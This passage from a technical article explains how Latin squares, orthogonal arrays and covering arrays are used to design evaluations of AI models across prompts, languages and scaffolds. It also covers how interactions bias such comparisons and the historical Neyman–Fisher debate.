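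For most other orders, the size of the largest possible set is unknown. Order 10 is the smallest unsolved case, and its largest set has between two and six squares, according to *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025). Rosin (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares (MOLS) at 33 Orders*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find larger sets than were previously known for 33 orders. One of them, a set of four squares of order 22, completed the proof that at least four orthogonal squares exist for every order above 10.

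### From squares to orthogonal arrays

With several factors, a list is easier to read than a square. The top left cell of the developer's plan becomes the line "prompt 1, English, version A, scaffold α". The sixteen lines together form an *orthogonal array*, a kind of plan that the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in the 1940s.

Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, give the general definition. An array OA(*N*, *k*, *s*, *t*) lists *N* runs for *k* factors with *s* levels each. For any *t* of the factors, every combination of their levels appears in *N*/*s*ᵗ runs. The number *t* is the array's *strength*.

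A set of *m* orthogonal squares of order *n* is equivalent to an OA(*n*², *m* + 2, *n*, 2). The first two columns of the array give a cell's row and column, and each remaining column gives the cell's letter in one of the squares. Strength 2 requires every pair of columns in the array to contain each combination of values once. For the row and column numbers, this means that the array lists each cell once. For the row numbers and one square's letters, it means that each letter appears once in every row, and the same holds for the square's columns. For two squares' letters, it is the definition of orthogonality. Rosin reverses this argument to obtain squares from an array.

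Rao also proved a lower limit on the number of runs. For strength 2 it is

*N* ≥ 1 + *k*(*s* − 1),

because the overall average needs one degree of freedom and each factor needs *s* − 1. Four factors with three levels need at least 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 runs, and this array has exactly nine:

| Run | Model | Prompt | Language | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
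| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The language number is the model number plus the prompt number, and the scaffold number is the model number plus twice the prompt number. Both sums are taken modulo 3, so only the remainder after division by 3 is kept. These are the formulas for a pair of orthogonal squares of odd order, so the array is a pair of 3 by 3 squares written as a list.

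The design uses nine runs instead of 81, but those runs cover only nine of the 27 combinations of any three factors. Model 0 runs only with prompt 0 in language 0, prompt 1 in language 1 and prompt 2 in language 2. If those prompts suit those languages, model 0 will look better than it is. Statisticians call this mixing of two effects in one estimate *aliasing*.

An array of strength 3 prevents this mixing. The evaluator runs all 27 combinations of model, prompt and language, and sets the scaffold for each run by *x*₄ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ modulo 3. For any three of the four factors, each of the 27 combinations of levels then appears exactly once. Each model is therefore tested with all nine pairs of prompt and language, so any interaction between prompts and languages affects every model's average equally. The same is true for the other two pairs of nuisance factors. Two-factor interactions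 still mix with one another, and main effects still mix with three-factor interactions. This design takes three times as many runs.

The number of levels has a large influence on the size of an array, as these examples show:

| Factors | Levels of each | Strength | Runs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2,048 |
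| 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 128 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used an array of the last kind to study five changes to the training of small language models. The researchers trained the 16 configurations with an odd number of changes switched on: five with one change, ten with three and one with all five. This separates the five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. Estimating these 15 effects and the overall average uses all 16 configurations, so the researchers trained each configuration with two seeds. Higher-order interactions are still mixed in with the estimates, and the researchers warn that a small measured effect could combine two large ones with opposite signs.

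### Unequal levels and impossible combinations

Real factors rarely have the same number of levels. Mixed orthogonal arrays allow for this. Lin and Stufken show one that handles four two-level factors and one three-level factor in 12 runs instead of 48. But a mixed array doesn't always reduce the number of runs. At strength 2, the number of runs must be a multiple of the product of the numbers of levels for every pair of factors. With eleven models, four languages and six prompts, it must be a multiple of 44, 66 and 24. The smallest such number is 264, which is also the number of runs needed to test every combination.

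An evaluator who only wants to compare the models needs half as many runs. If scores are additive, the comparison is fair as long as each model runs equally often in every language and equally often with every prompt, even if some pairings of language and prompt occur more often than others. The number of runs per model must then be divisible by both 4 and 6. The smallest such number is 12, which makes 132 runs in total.

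Combinations that can't run are a more serious obstacle. If version D doesn't work in scaffold α, that pair never occurs, so no array of strength 2 can include both. The evaluator can drop the version or the scaffold, or use a plan that is only nearly balanced.

### Three prompt components out of fifteen

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) built nearly balanced plans for an experiment to find which of 15 instructions help Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, solve the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Models tend to follow instructions less well when given many of them, so every prompt contained exactly three. This rules out an ordinary array of strength 2, which would include each instruction in half of the runs, because with three per prompt the average instruction appears in only a fifth.

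The budget of 21 runs covered less than 5 percent of the 455 possible prompts. It provided 63 places for 15 components, an average of 4.2 each, so the most even plan uses twelve components four times and three components five times. The paper lists an imbalance of zero for some of its plans, which can't be exact. There are 105 pairs of components, and 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of them, so at least 42 pairs never occur together. With 35 runs, the plan could be exactly balanced, with each component appearing seven times and each pair once.

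Xie and colleagues used a computer search to keep both counts nearly even. They tuned three of their plans with a small pilot experiment and compared them with six others, one of them random. For each plan, Llama answered the same 200 problems under all 21 prompts. The results from all three tuned plans pointed to the same two instructions as harmful, one to define variables and set up equations and the other to organise the information in a table or list. Results from two of the three also identified "Think through this step by step" and an instruction to solve each part separately as helpful.

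The researchers then tested the plans' predictions on new problems, where Llama scored about 83 percent without any of the instructions. For each plan, they combined the three instructions with the worst estimated effects into one prompt and the three with the best into another. For eight of the nine plans, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The exception was a tuned plan, the one whose estimates had fitted its own 21 scores most closely. The "best" prompts hardly helped, with a largest gain of 1.8 points (standard error 1.6). The random plan's "best" prompt gained 1.1 points, the same as that of one of the tuned plans.

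Xie and colleagues attribute the random plan's success to chance, because only one of its estimated effects had passed their significance checks. They may be right, but one random plan is too little evidence to judge by. The experiment shows that a nearly balanced plan is feasible under an awkward constraint, but it gives little reason to think that such a plan leads to better prompts than a random one of the same size.

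### Prompt length as a context factor

Yu and colleagues tested two treatments in prompts for DeepSeek's deepseek-v4pro model: whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt included mathematical formulas. Prompt length and the precision of the role description were context factors, which the researchers wanted to keep from distorting the comparison.

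The task was to prove the standard statistical result that the sample mean is the best unbiased estimator of a normal distribution's mean. A fixed rule awarded up to six points for the steps of the proof and subtracted one point for every 1,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes. Four two-level factors give only 16 combinations, so the researchers ran all of them, eight times each.

Moving the role description had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.055. Including formulas had a coefficient of 0.283. Because the two levels of each factor were coded as +1 and −1, the difference between prompts with and without formulas is twice the coefficient, or about 0.57 points. The researchers had set 0.5 as the smallest combined coefficient of practical interest. The combined estimate was 0.288, significantly below this threshold, and they concluded that neither decision deserves much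 effort in similar tasks. The evidence comes from one proof and one model.

Their method, which could stop the experiment early, reached this conclusion after four of the eight batches. Three rival methods reached no conclusion after all eight. Two of the rivals also measured the evidence differently, so the earlier result can't be attributed entirely to the balanced plan.

The full crossing was feasible because there were only four factors. For larger experiments, Yu and colleagues recommend arrays of strength 3, which keep interactions between treatments and context factors out of the estimated treatment effects. With seven two-level factors, such an array needs 16 runs per batch, compared with 128 for the full crossing.

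### Coverage without balance

Software testers also have to choose a few combinations out of many, but they mainly want to know whether any combination causes a failure, so each one needs to occur only once. A *covering array* of strength *t* includes every combination of levels of any *t* factors at least once, whereas an orthogonal array includes them all equally often.

Covering every pair of settings takes far fewer runs than balancing them. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows six tests that cover every pair of settings for ten on–off switches, which have 1,024 combinations in all. An orthogonal array of strength 2 for ten switches needs 12 runs, because Rao's limit requires at least 11 and the number of runs must be a multiple of four.

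The saving makes covering arrays unsuitable for measuring effects. Another array from the same paper covers every pair of settings for four switches in five tests:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Switch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off |

Suppose switches 2, 3 and 4 each add 6 points to a score and switch 1 adds nothing. Tests 1 and 5, which have switch 1 on, gain 18 and 0 points, an average of 9. The other three tests gain 6 points each, so switch 1 appears to add 3 points. Estimating all four effects together would correct this error, but it would use up all five scores. With six tests for ten switches, this correction is impossible because there are more unknowns than scores.

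Covering arrays handle impossible combinations better because the tester can leave them out. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 34 of the 36 combinations are valid, and the test suite uses only those. However, forbidding some pairs makes it much harder to find the smallest possible array. Serra and colleagues find that it often still helps to have each switch on about as often as off.

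Some developers have used covering arrays to plan evaluations of language models. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*, considered a program that summarises computer code, whose prompts, inputs and settings allowed about 200,000 combinations. The plan they show covers all pairs of settings in 13 tests. They also propose an analysis of variance to find which settings matter most, but the plan varies 15 settings, and 13 average scores can't separate 15 effects. The plan is better suited to finding a combination that works well, or one that fails. *TestifAI* (2026) similarly criticises covering methods in general for aiming for diverse tests without modelling how interactions affect a system's behaviour.

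The guarantee a covering array provides also depends on how the tester defines the factors. *M³-Test* (2026) uses altered versions of images and questions to test models that answer questions about images. If the image version is one factor and the question version is another, covering all pairs requires running every image version with every question version. If the tester instead treats the type and level of each alteration as separate factors, a smaller array can cover all pairs of their values, but it will leave some combinations of image version and question version untested.

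## What a Latin square measures when its factors interact

The developer's 4 by 4 square ranked the four versions correctly, but its invented scores contained no interactions. Real scores may contain several, and some of them become part of the measured differences between models.

### Which interactions cancel

With every possible interaction added to the additive formula, the score of model *k* with prompt *i* in language *j* is

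*y* = *μ* + *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *t*ₖ + (*rc*)ᵢⱼ + (*rt*)ᵢₖ + (*ct*)ⱼₖ + (*rct*)ᵢⱼₖ + *e*

The term (*rc*) is the prompt-by-language interaction, which raises or lowers the scores of all models alike. The terms (*rt*) and (*ct*) are the model-specific effects of the prompt and the language. The three-way term (*rct*) is any further effect specific to this combination of model, prompt and language. Each interaction sums to zero over the levels of any one of its factors, because a nonzero sum would count as a main effect or a simpler interaction.

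Now take the average of model A's *n* scores. A runs once with every prompt, so its model-by-prompt terms are a complete set and sum to zero. A also runs once in every language, so its model-by-language terms sum to zero as well. But A meets only *n* of the *n*² pairings of prompt and language, and nothing makes the terms for those *n* pairings sum to zero. The same is true of the three-way terms. This leaves

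average for A = *μ* + *t*ₐ + average of A's *n* prompt-by-language terms + average of A's *n* three-way terms + average error.

The evaluator sees only the total, so both of these interactions are aliased with the model effect.

The other interactions cancel only over the levels in the plan. If A does unusually well with prompt 2 in a 4 by 4 square, that result rightly counts for a quarter of A's average, but the average is no guide to how A would do with a fifth prompt. A's lead over B on any single prompt may also be quite different from its average lead. Richardson (2018), in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, reports that the psychologist Reese objected in 1997 that counterbalancing controls a variable only if that variable doesn't interact with the treatments. This is right for a single prompt but too strict for an average over the prompts in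 the plan.

The same reasoning applies to the estimates for prompts and languages. The Hindi column contains every prompt once and every model once, but only *n* of the *n*² pairings of model and prompt. Each main effect is therefore mixed with the interaction between the other two factors:

| Estimated effect | Two-factor interaction mixed with it |
|---|---|
| Model | Prompt by language |
| Prompt | Model by language |
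| Language | Model by prompt |

The three-way interaction is mixed with all three estimates. Any part of an interaction that doesn't enter an estimate goes into the residuals, where it looks like random error.

In a 4 by 4 square, the prompt-by-language interaction has 3 × 3 = 9 degrees of freedom. Three of them coincide with the differences between models and the other six with the error. In a 2 by 2 square, the interaction has one degree of freedom, which is the same one that measures the difference between the two models. Suppose model A runs prompt 1 in English and prompt 2 in Hindi, while model B runs the other two combinations. If the developer wrote prompt 1 in English and prompt 2 in Hindi, A gets both originals and B gets both translations. A's lead could then be entirely due to the translations. According to Richardson, the psychologist Grant pointed out this flaw in 1948 and noted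 that psychologists often used the design, giving half the participants two conditions in one order and the other half the reverse order.

### Three identical models

A 3 by 3 example shows how badly a single square can mislead. Models A, B and C are identical. The three prompts were originally in English, Spanish and Hindi, and each also exists in translation in the other two languages. The overall average is 60. An original adds 6 points and a translation subtracts 3, so every model scores 66 with an original and 57 with a translation. There is no random error. The evaluator draws this square:

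| | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (from English) | A 66 | B 57 | C 57 |
| Prompt 2 (from Spanish) | C 57 | A 66 | B 57 |
| Prompt 3 (from Hindi) | B 57 | C 57 | A 66 |

Model A happens to get all three originals. It averages 66, while B and C each average 57. Every prompt and every language averages 60, so the additive formula fits all nine scores with zero residuals by giving A an effect of +6 and B and C −3 each. A appears to lead by 9 points with no error, and the nine scores contain no evidence against that lead.

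Another draw gives a different result:

| | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (from English) | A 66 | B 57 | C 57 |
| Prompt 2 (from Spanish) | B 57 | C 66 | A 57 |
| Prompt 3 (from Hindi) | C 57 | A 57 | B 66 |

Each model now gets one original and two translations, so all three models average 60, which is correct. The interaction now appears entirely in the residuals, which are +6 in three cells and −3 in six. Their squares sum to 162, and with two degrees of freedom the error mean square is 81.

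There are 12 Latin squares of order 3. In six, one model gets all the originals, and in the other six the models get equal shares. A leads B by 9 points in two of the 12, trails by 9 in two and ties in eight. The average lead over all 12 squares is zero, so the estimate is unbiased. But the evaluator draws only one square, and the standard deviation of the lead across squares is 5.2 points.

The usual significance test does even worse. In the first kind of square, the mean square is 81 for models and 0 for error. In the second kind, these values are reversed. Both mean squares therefore average 40.5 over the 12 squares, as theory predicts when the treatments are the same. With two degrees of freedom each for models and error, the ratio of the model mean square to the error mean square must exceed 19 to be significant at the 5 percent level. This ratio is infinite in half of the squares and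 zero in the rest, so the test finds a difference between identical models half of the time instead of one time in twenty.

A *randomisation test* avoids this false alarm. The evaluator keeps the nine scores in their cells, recalculates the ratio for each of the 12 squares that could have come up, and counts how many give a ratio at least as large as the actual one. For the first square, six of the 12 do, so the *p*-value is 0.5. No single 3 by 3 square can give a lower *p*-value, because the three models' names can be arranged in six ways without changing the ratio. For squares made by shuffling the 4 by 4 cyclic square, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1 in 18, or 0.056, which still isn't significant at the usual level.

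The evaluator also can't tell from the second square which factors interact, because its nine scores fit at least three explanations equally well. The true one involves originals and translations. Another is that A does best with prompt 1, C with prompt 2 and B with prompt 3, and a third is that A does best in English, C in Spanish and B in Hindi. Only further runs could separate these explanations. For example, A with prompt 1 in Spanish would score 66 if A does best with that prompt, and 57 under either of the other two explanations.

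### Standard errors that are too large or too small

Larger squares and less regular interactions give less extreme results. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) gives general formulas for a randomly chosen square, and their *Supplement* derives them step by step. The next table applies these formulas to the developer's 4 by 4 square, where the random error has a variance of 2. Each line adds one kind of interaction with a typical size (root mean square) of 3 points.

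| Interaction present | Average error mean square | Standard error calculated from it | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt by language | 18 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model by prompt | 18 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Model by language | 18 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Three-way | 7.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The standard errors are for the difference between two versions, averaged over everything in the plan. Prompt-by-language interactions make the comparison three times less precise, which would make the true 2-point gap between versions A and B hard to detect. On average over random squares, the calculated standard error correctly reflects this loss.

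Model-by-prompt and model-by-language interactions leave the comparison as precise as before, but they inflate the error estimate, so the developer would dismiss real differences as noise. Three-way interactions disturb the versions' averages more than the error estimate accounts for, so the developer would find too many differences.

### Neyman against Fisher

Statisticians argued for decades about whether the Latin square's test is too lenient or too strict. In March 1935 Neyman read a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society. He wanted to know each treatment's average yield if a farmer applied it to the whole field. The equivalent for an AI model is its average over all *n*² combinations of prompt and language. Neyman considered it "immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to local differences in the soil.

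Neyman compared the expected treatment and error mean squares when treatments are equal on average. He found that the two agree for randomised blocks, which balance a single nuisance factor. In Latin squares, he found that the error mean square tends to be smaller than the treatment mean square, so the test would have a "tendency to discover differentiation when it does not exist". He thought the bias would probably be negligible in practice.

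Bailey's 2018 lecture describes the charge differently, saying Neyman claimed that the estimates themselves are biased. But the passages that Sabbaghi and Rubin quote are about the significance test, and Sabbaghi and Rubin credit Neyman with correctly showing that the estimated difference between two treatments is unbiased.

Fisher opened the discussion by saying that Neyman had been "somewhat unwise in his choice of topics". He replied that Neyman had misunderstood the purpose of the test. Neyman's question might be the more important one, Fisher said, but the test was not meant to answer it. He also pointed to an equation in Neyman's appendix as the source of the error, without saying what was missing from it. The two men never reconciled.

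Fisher and Neyman were testing different versions of the null hypothesis that the treatments have no effect. Fisher's version, now called the *sharp null hypothesis*, is that the treatments give the same result on every plot, while Neyman's is that they give the same result on average. Suppose model X beats model Y by 4 points with prompt 1 and loses by 4 points with prompt 2. Neyman's hypothesis is then true over these two prompts, but Fisher's is false. Both hypotheses are true for the three identical models in the 3 by 3 example.

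In *Added values* (2004), Senn argues that Fisher understood Neyman's hypothesis and rejected it as foolish. Senn invites doubters to find a field on which two treatments known to differ are exactly equal on average. Gelman (2013), in *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher*, agrees that the hypothesis is odd but prefers Neyman's approach for estimation, because he wants to know the average effect and sees no reason to assume that the effect is identical for everyone.

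Someone choosing between two AI models is usually in Gelman's position, because the models certainly differ and the person needs to know by how much. Fisher's hypothesis suits tasks such as checking whether moving a model to new hardware has changed its answers at all.

### What the later statisticians concluded

In 1957 the statisticians Martin Wilk and Oscar Kempthorne allowed treatments to interact with rows and columns and found, contrary to Neyman, that the error mean square is usually too large, which makes the test too strict. Kempthorne had already noted in 1952 that such interactions enter the error mean square but not the treatment mean square. He also considered this a drawback of large squares, because their rows and columns have more opportunities to interact with the treatments.

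Kempthorne chaired a six-week institute on the subject in Boulder, Colorado, the same year. David Cox attended, and in 1958 he published a paper arguing that Neyman had asked the wrong question. Cox wrote that the average effect of a treatment may not be very helpful if the effect varies substantially from plot to plot, and that experimenters who suspect such variation should design the experiment to detect and explain it. Kempthorne later came to a similar view, and by 1975 he was calling tests of main effects in the presence of interaction, without further information, "an exercise in fatuity".

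Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, defends Fisher's assumption of additivity. In forty years of practice, Bailey had never worked with experimental units that were a random sample from a fixed population. Researchers used the plots, animals or students they could get, then applied the results to others. Bailey argues that they can't do this unless a treatment adds the same amount everywhere, on some suitable scale. Benchmarks have the same problem, because their prompts are rarely a random sample of the prompts that users will write. But additivity can still be false, and if model A's lead over model B depends on the prompt, an evaluator who assumes a constant lead will extrapolate wrongly.

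Sabbaghi and Rubin found a mistake in Neyman's algebra. His formula for the error mean square left out the interactions of treatments with rows and with columns, which inflate the error mean square. Without these terms, only the three-way interactions could make the error and treatment mean squares differ, and they make the test look too lenient. The corrected formulas allow a difference in either direction. In one of the paper's 3 by 3 examples, the expected mean squares are 252 for error and 172 for treatments, and in another they are 5.0 and 6.8.

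Neyman's student P. V. Sukhatme had seemed to confirm the original claim in 1935 with two sampling experiments, but neither included interactions between treatments and rows or columns, so the missing terms were zero in both. According to Sabbaghi and Rubin, Wilk and Kempthorne's formulas were correct, but their general conclusion was not. Whether the error mean square is too large or too small depends on which interactions are stronger, and researchers can't determine that from a single square.

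Even equal mean squares don't guarantee a sound test. In the 3 by 3 example, the test rejects a true hypothesis far too often, and in a 4 by 4 example from Sabbaghi and Rubin, it never rejects one. There, two cells on the diagonal score 1 under every treatment and all the others score 0. The ratio of the mean squares is 3 when the same treatment gets both of the cells that score 1 and 0.5 otherwise, and both ratios are below the 4.76 required for significance.

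Sabbaghi and Rubin blame the quarrel for making additive models standard in experimental design. They would rather have researchers use knowledge of the application to model how each unit responds to each treatment. Cox's advice is easier for an evaluator to follow. Senn says that nobody literally believes in additivity, but that worrying about it is pointless when nothing can be done, as when ethical rules forbid another clinical trial. That seldom applies to evaluators, who can usually run the same models again under other conditions.

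### A test for non-additivity

In 1949 the statistician John Tukey published a test for interactions that needs no repeated runs, and in 1955 he wrote about non-additivity in Latin squares. The evaluator fits the additive formula and squares each predicted score's distance from the overall average. The evaluator then removes the row, column and letter effects from these squared distances and checks whether the formula's residuals correlate with what remains. If the true effects multiply instead of adding, the residuals tend to be positive for the highest and lowest predictions and negative for those in the middle. The test takes one degree of freedom from the error.

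For the developer's sixteen scores, this pattern accounts for about 0.001 of the error sum of squares of 12. There is no sign of an interaction, which is correct because the true effects were additive.

The test detects only interactions that follow this pattern. In the 3 by 3 example it finds nothing in either square, because the first has no residuals and the second has a predicted score of 60 in every cell, which makes all the squared distances zero. The test is useful for finding a badly chosen scale, but it can completely miss the interaction when a prompt works best in its original language.

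*A New ANOVA Model for Non-Additive Data* splits the interaction in a table of rows and columns into several parts, each with its own mean square. In a Latin square the AI model also changes from cell to cell, so an apparent pattern in the rows and columns may come from the AI models. Fisher suggested a simpler clue to interaction in a 1938 letter, which Senn quotes. If two varieties have the same average yield but one varies more, it must be the better variety in some circumstances and the worse in others. The same would apply to two AI models with the same average score if one varied more across conditions. But a 4 by 4 square gives only four scores per model, too few to compare variances reliably.

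### Changing the scale

Some interactions disappear when the measurements are put on another scale. Kempthorne gave an example in which a treatment adds 5 to the square root of every yield. An experimenter whose plots would otherwise yield 25, 64 and 100 would find gains of 75, 105 and 125. Another, whose plots would otherwise yield between 9 and 16, would find gains of only 55 to 65. The two would agree only if they both reported the effect on the square root.

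Senn describes a study of six groups of rats in which the variation within groups differed strongly. After a logarithmic transformation, a test no longer found a significant difference in variation.

For percentages of correct answers, the natural scale is often the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A prompt that raises a model from 60 to 70 percent raises its logit from 0.41 to 0.85. The same increase of 0.44 would take another model from 95 to 96.7 percent. The prompt's effect would then be additive in logits, even though it adds 10 percentage points to one score and 1.7 to the other.

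The logit can't remove every interaction. If X beats Y with prompt 1 and loses with prompt 2, it does so on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. The pattern across originals and translations in the 3 by 3 example also remains, because the scores take only two values and a new scale just changes the distance between them. A score of 100 percent has an infinite logit, so the evaluator has to adjust the score or fit a statistical model to the individual right and wrong answers.

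Changing the scale can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose X scores 99 percent with one prompt and 51 with another, while Y scores 78 with both. Y has the higher average percentage (78 against 75), but X has the higher average logit (2.32 against 1.27). Percentages are the right scale for finding out which model gets more questions right. Kempthorne thought that experimenters should analyse their data on the additive scale even if farmers would struggle to understand the result. Sabbaghi and Rubin disagree, and think that defining the effect of interest clearly matters more than finding a scale on which it is constant.

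### Using several squares

Textbooks recommend extra squares mainly to gain degrees of freedom for error, as Zhu (2005) does in *Statistics 514*. Extra squares also reduce aliasing if they differ from one another. Repeating the same square with new sampling seeds leaves the aliasing unchanged, so A would lead by 9 points in every repeat of the first 3 by 3 square.

Each newly drawn square gives the models different combinations of prompt and language. Two independent squares reduce the standard deviation of the false lead from 5.2 points to 3.7, and four reduce it to 2.6. Comparing squares can also reveal an interaction. If A leads by 9 points in one square and ties in the next, and reruns with new seeds vary far less than that, the factors must interact. An interaction can still go unnoticed, because in one pair of squares out of twelve the same model gets all the originals in both.

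Four squares of order 3 take 36 runs, more than the 27 needed to test every combination. The evaluator can instead cover all 27 with three squares. To make the second, the evaluator keeps the first square's layout but replaces A with B, B with C and C with A. The same replacements in the second square produce the third. Every model is then tested with every pairing of prompt and language, so the false lead disappears. Stopping after two squares would leave one of the three identical models 4.5 points behind the others.

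Replicated squares can also make some interactions testable. Doncaster and Davey analyse a set of 3 by 3 squares, with 27 runs in total, that allows a separate test of each two-factor interaction, assuming that nothing interacts with the square itself. An evaluator who needs only a fair comparison of models can use an array of strength 3, which keeps the prompt-by-language interaction out of the model averages but needs more runs, or can give every model the same conditions, which cancels the interaction without extra runs.

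### Warnings from industry and marketing

In the 1980s many engineers used orthogonal arrays and similar plans to improve industrial products. In a 1989 article, "Let's All Beware the Latin Square", the statistician J. S. Hunter warned that an engineer who uses a Latin square when the factors interact may mistake an interaction for a main effect.

Some advocates of such plans replied that interactions hardly matter in industry, a claim Box rejected the same year in a report listed in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*. He wanted engineers to begin with a simple plan that tests all eight combinations of three two-level factors. He thought the gain could be enormous even if they never learned another design and judged the results by eye. Such a plan estimates every interaction separately, but without repeated runs it leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating the error.

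Marketing researchers used Latin squares for twenty years and then stopped. The design suits retail experiments because sales vary between stores and between weeks. In *An Experiment in Marketing*, Burrows analysed sales from one such square. He warned that adding up sales over stores and periods relies on tacit assumptions that don't always hold, but he didn't find the requirements of a proper analysis unusually restrictive. Additivity is the assumption most likely to fail. If a rival opens next to one store during one week, that store's sales fall in that week only, and the analysis wrongly attributes the drop to the display being tested there.

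Hamlin (2005), in *The rise and fall of the Latin Square in marketing*, reports that the design entered the field in 1953, became very influential and disappeared abruptly from marketing publications after 1973. Hamlin attributes the disappearance partly to researchers applying the design increasingly badly, which compromised their results. At about the same time, researchers wrongly came to believe that full and fractional factorial designs, which test all or a selected part of the combinations of several factors, were more capable. Hamlin concludes that marketing researchers gave up a tool that is still unmatched in some situations.

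The second reason is convincing for experiments in stores, because a store can try only one display in a week. A fractional factorial also has aliasing, and a 3 by 3 Latin square is a fractional factorial with nine of the 27 combinations.

Researchers have continued to apply Latin squares poorly since the design's years of use in marketing. Richardson examined five psychology papers from 2016 that used Latin squares to balance the order of conditions. None explained how the researchers had chosen the square, and none appeared to include the design in the analysis. One lead author told Richardson that his team had rotated three conditions through the same sequence, and had left order out of the analysis because nine participants provided too few degrees of freedom.

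## The case for giving every model the same conditions

In a Latin square, each model runs with different pairings of prompt and language, so an interaction between prompts and languages can look like a difference between models. The simplest remedy is to run every model under the same pairings. Agricultural statisticians would call this a randomised block design, with each pairing as a block.

### What shared conditions cancel

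The score of model *k* with prompt *i* in language *j* has a part *g* that is the same for every model, a part *h* that is specific to the model, and a random error *e*. The second line below subtracts the score of another model, *l*, under the same condition:

*y*ᵢⱼₖ = *g*ᵢⱼ + *h*ᵢⱼₖ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ

*y*ᵢⱼₖ − *y*ᵢⱼₗ = *h*ᵢⱼₖ − *h*ᵢⱼₗ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ − *e*ᵢⱼₗ

The common part *g* contains the overall average, the prompt effect, the language effect and the prompt-by-language interaction. It cancels within each condition, so it also cancels from the difference between two models' averages, whichever conditions the evaluator chose.

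Subtraction doesn't remove the specific part *h*, which contains the model's own effect and its interactions with prompts, with languages and with pairings of the two. But if the shared conditions include every prompt equally often and every language equally often, each model's interactions with prompts sum to zero, and so do its interactions with languages, as in a Latin square. Only random error and the three-way interaction of model, prompt and language can then disturb the comparison.

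The developer could run all four versions with prompt 1 in English, prompt 2 in Spanish, prompt 3 in Hindi and prompt 4 in Swahili. This takes sixteen runs, as many as the square. Suppose the Spanish text of prompt 2 contains a mistake that costs any version 8 points. In the developer's shuffled square, only version B runs with this text. Without random errors, the averages would be:

| Version | Latin square | Four shared conditions |
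|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 68 |
| B | 66 | 66 |
| C | 66 | 64 |
| D | 64 | 62 |

B and C tie in the Latin square, while shared conditions preserve the true gaps of 2 points. In the 3 by 3 example, the three identical models would always have tied under shared conditions.

The averages are less reliable than the gaps between versions. Over all sixteen pairings, the mistake lowers each version's average by only half a point, so A's true average is 69.5, not 68. A developer who wants to publish A's score, and not just its lead over B, has to consider which conditions the plan includes.

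### Degrees of freedom and missing models

With *n* models, *n* shared conditions take *n*² runs. The overall average uses one degree of freedom, and the models and the conditions use *n* − 1 each. The error keeps

*n*² − 1 − 2(*n* − 1) = (*n* − 1)².

A Latin square for *n* models leaves only (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) degrees of freedom for estimating error. With four models, giving every model the same conditions raises this from 6 to 9 and lowers the threshold for a significant difference from 2.45 to 2.26 standard errors. With three models, the threshold falls from 4.30 to 2.78.

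In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) considered six degrees of freedom inadequate and about twelve desirable. The number of conditions doesn't have to match the number of models, so four models can reach twelve degrees of freedom with five shared conditions. Eleven models could share twelve conditions that include each of four languages three times and each of six prompts twice.

Yates also valued randomised blocks because they provide a separate estimate of error for every comparison. Each shared condition gives one difference between versions A and B, and the spread of these differences shows how reliable their average is. The scores of C and D don't enter the calculation. If D crashes in half of its runs, the developer can leave it out and analyse the rest as planned, which Yates noted is impossible in a Latin square. The developer can also add a fifth version later by running it under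 the same four conditions.

In field trials, however, Latin squares were more precise than randomised blocks. Yates examined 75 Latin squares and 44 randomised block experiments from 1932 and 1933. On average, the squares removed 44 percent of the variation across the experimental site and the blocks removed 26 percent. This advantage doesn't carry over to AI models, because every model in a block gets the same text, while the plots in a block of land still differ from one another.

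### Varieties and fertilisers

An evaluator who runs every model only with prompt 1 in English also gives them all the same conditions. Any effect the prompt and language have on all models equally still cancels when the models are compared, but the comparison includes each model's particular reaction to that prompt in English, because there are no other conditions to average over.

Yates described the equivalent mistake in agriculture, using the example of a newly introduced crop, as sugar beet then was in England. One researcher compares fertilisers on a single variety, while another compares varieties at a single level of fertiliser. After three years, the second researcher finds that another variety is much better than the one used in the fertiliser trials. Both sets of results are precise, but the fertiliser results apply to a variety that farmers will no longer grow, and the variety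 results apply to a level of fertiliser that the first researcher won't recommend.

The best variety may also owe its advantage to its response to heavy fertiliser. Yates wrote that the yields may be about the same at customary levels. Similarly, two new models could tie on a short prompt written for an older model, even though one of them would perform much better with detailed instructions.

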